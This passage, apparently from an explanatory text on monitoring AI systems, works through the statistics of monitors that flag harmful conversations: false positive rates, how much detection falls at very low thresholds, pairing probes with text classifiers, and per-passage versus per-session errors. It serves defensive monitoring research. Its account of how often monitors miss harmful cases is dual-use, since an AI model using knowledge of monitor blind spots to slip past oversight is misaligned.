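For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%. Few tests are large enough to establish such a low rate. In Alfano and colleagues' test, one text classifier flagged none of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate was still 0.12%. To lower that limit to 0.009%, researchers would need about 43,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

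A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful conversations when the false positive rate must be very low. If scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow normal distributions with equal spread, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83% of harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 33% at 0.01%.

A second check helps much more. If a text classifier reviews the 10,089 flagged conversations, keeps 95% of the real cases and wrongly keeps 1% of the others, about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which makes a probe a good choice to pair with a text classifier.

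The false positive rate also depends on what counts as one decision. The sessions in Alfano and colleagues' test averaged about 20 labelled passages. If a monitor had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each passage independently, it would raise a false alarm in about 18% of harmless sessions of that length. This is the family-wise error rate again, with passages in place of voxels. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by the share of whole sessions flagged.

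A false alarm is a mistake about one conversation, and such mistakes accumulate for as long as the monitor runs. Researchers can also make a mistake about the network itself, by falsely naming a unit when they interpret a search. Bonferroni correction makes this second mistake less likely but does not reduce false alarms, because a neuron can pass the corrected test with an effect far too small for judging a single prompt. Conversely, the decoder that relies on unit B raises no false alarms in the example, even though it would be wrong to name B as the location of harmfulness.
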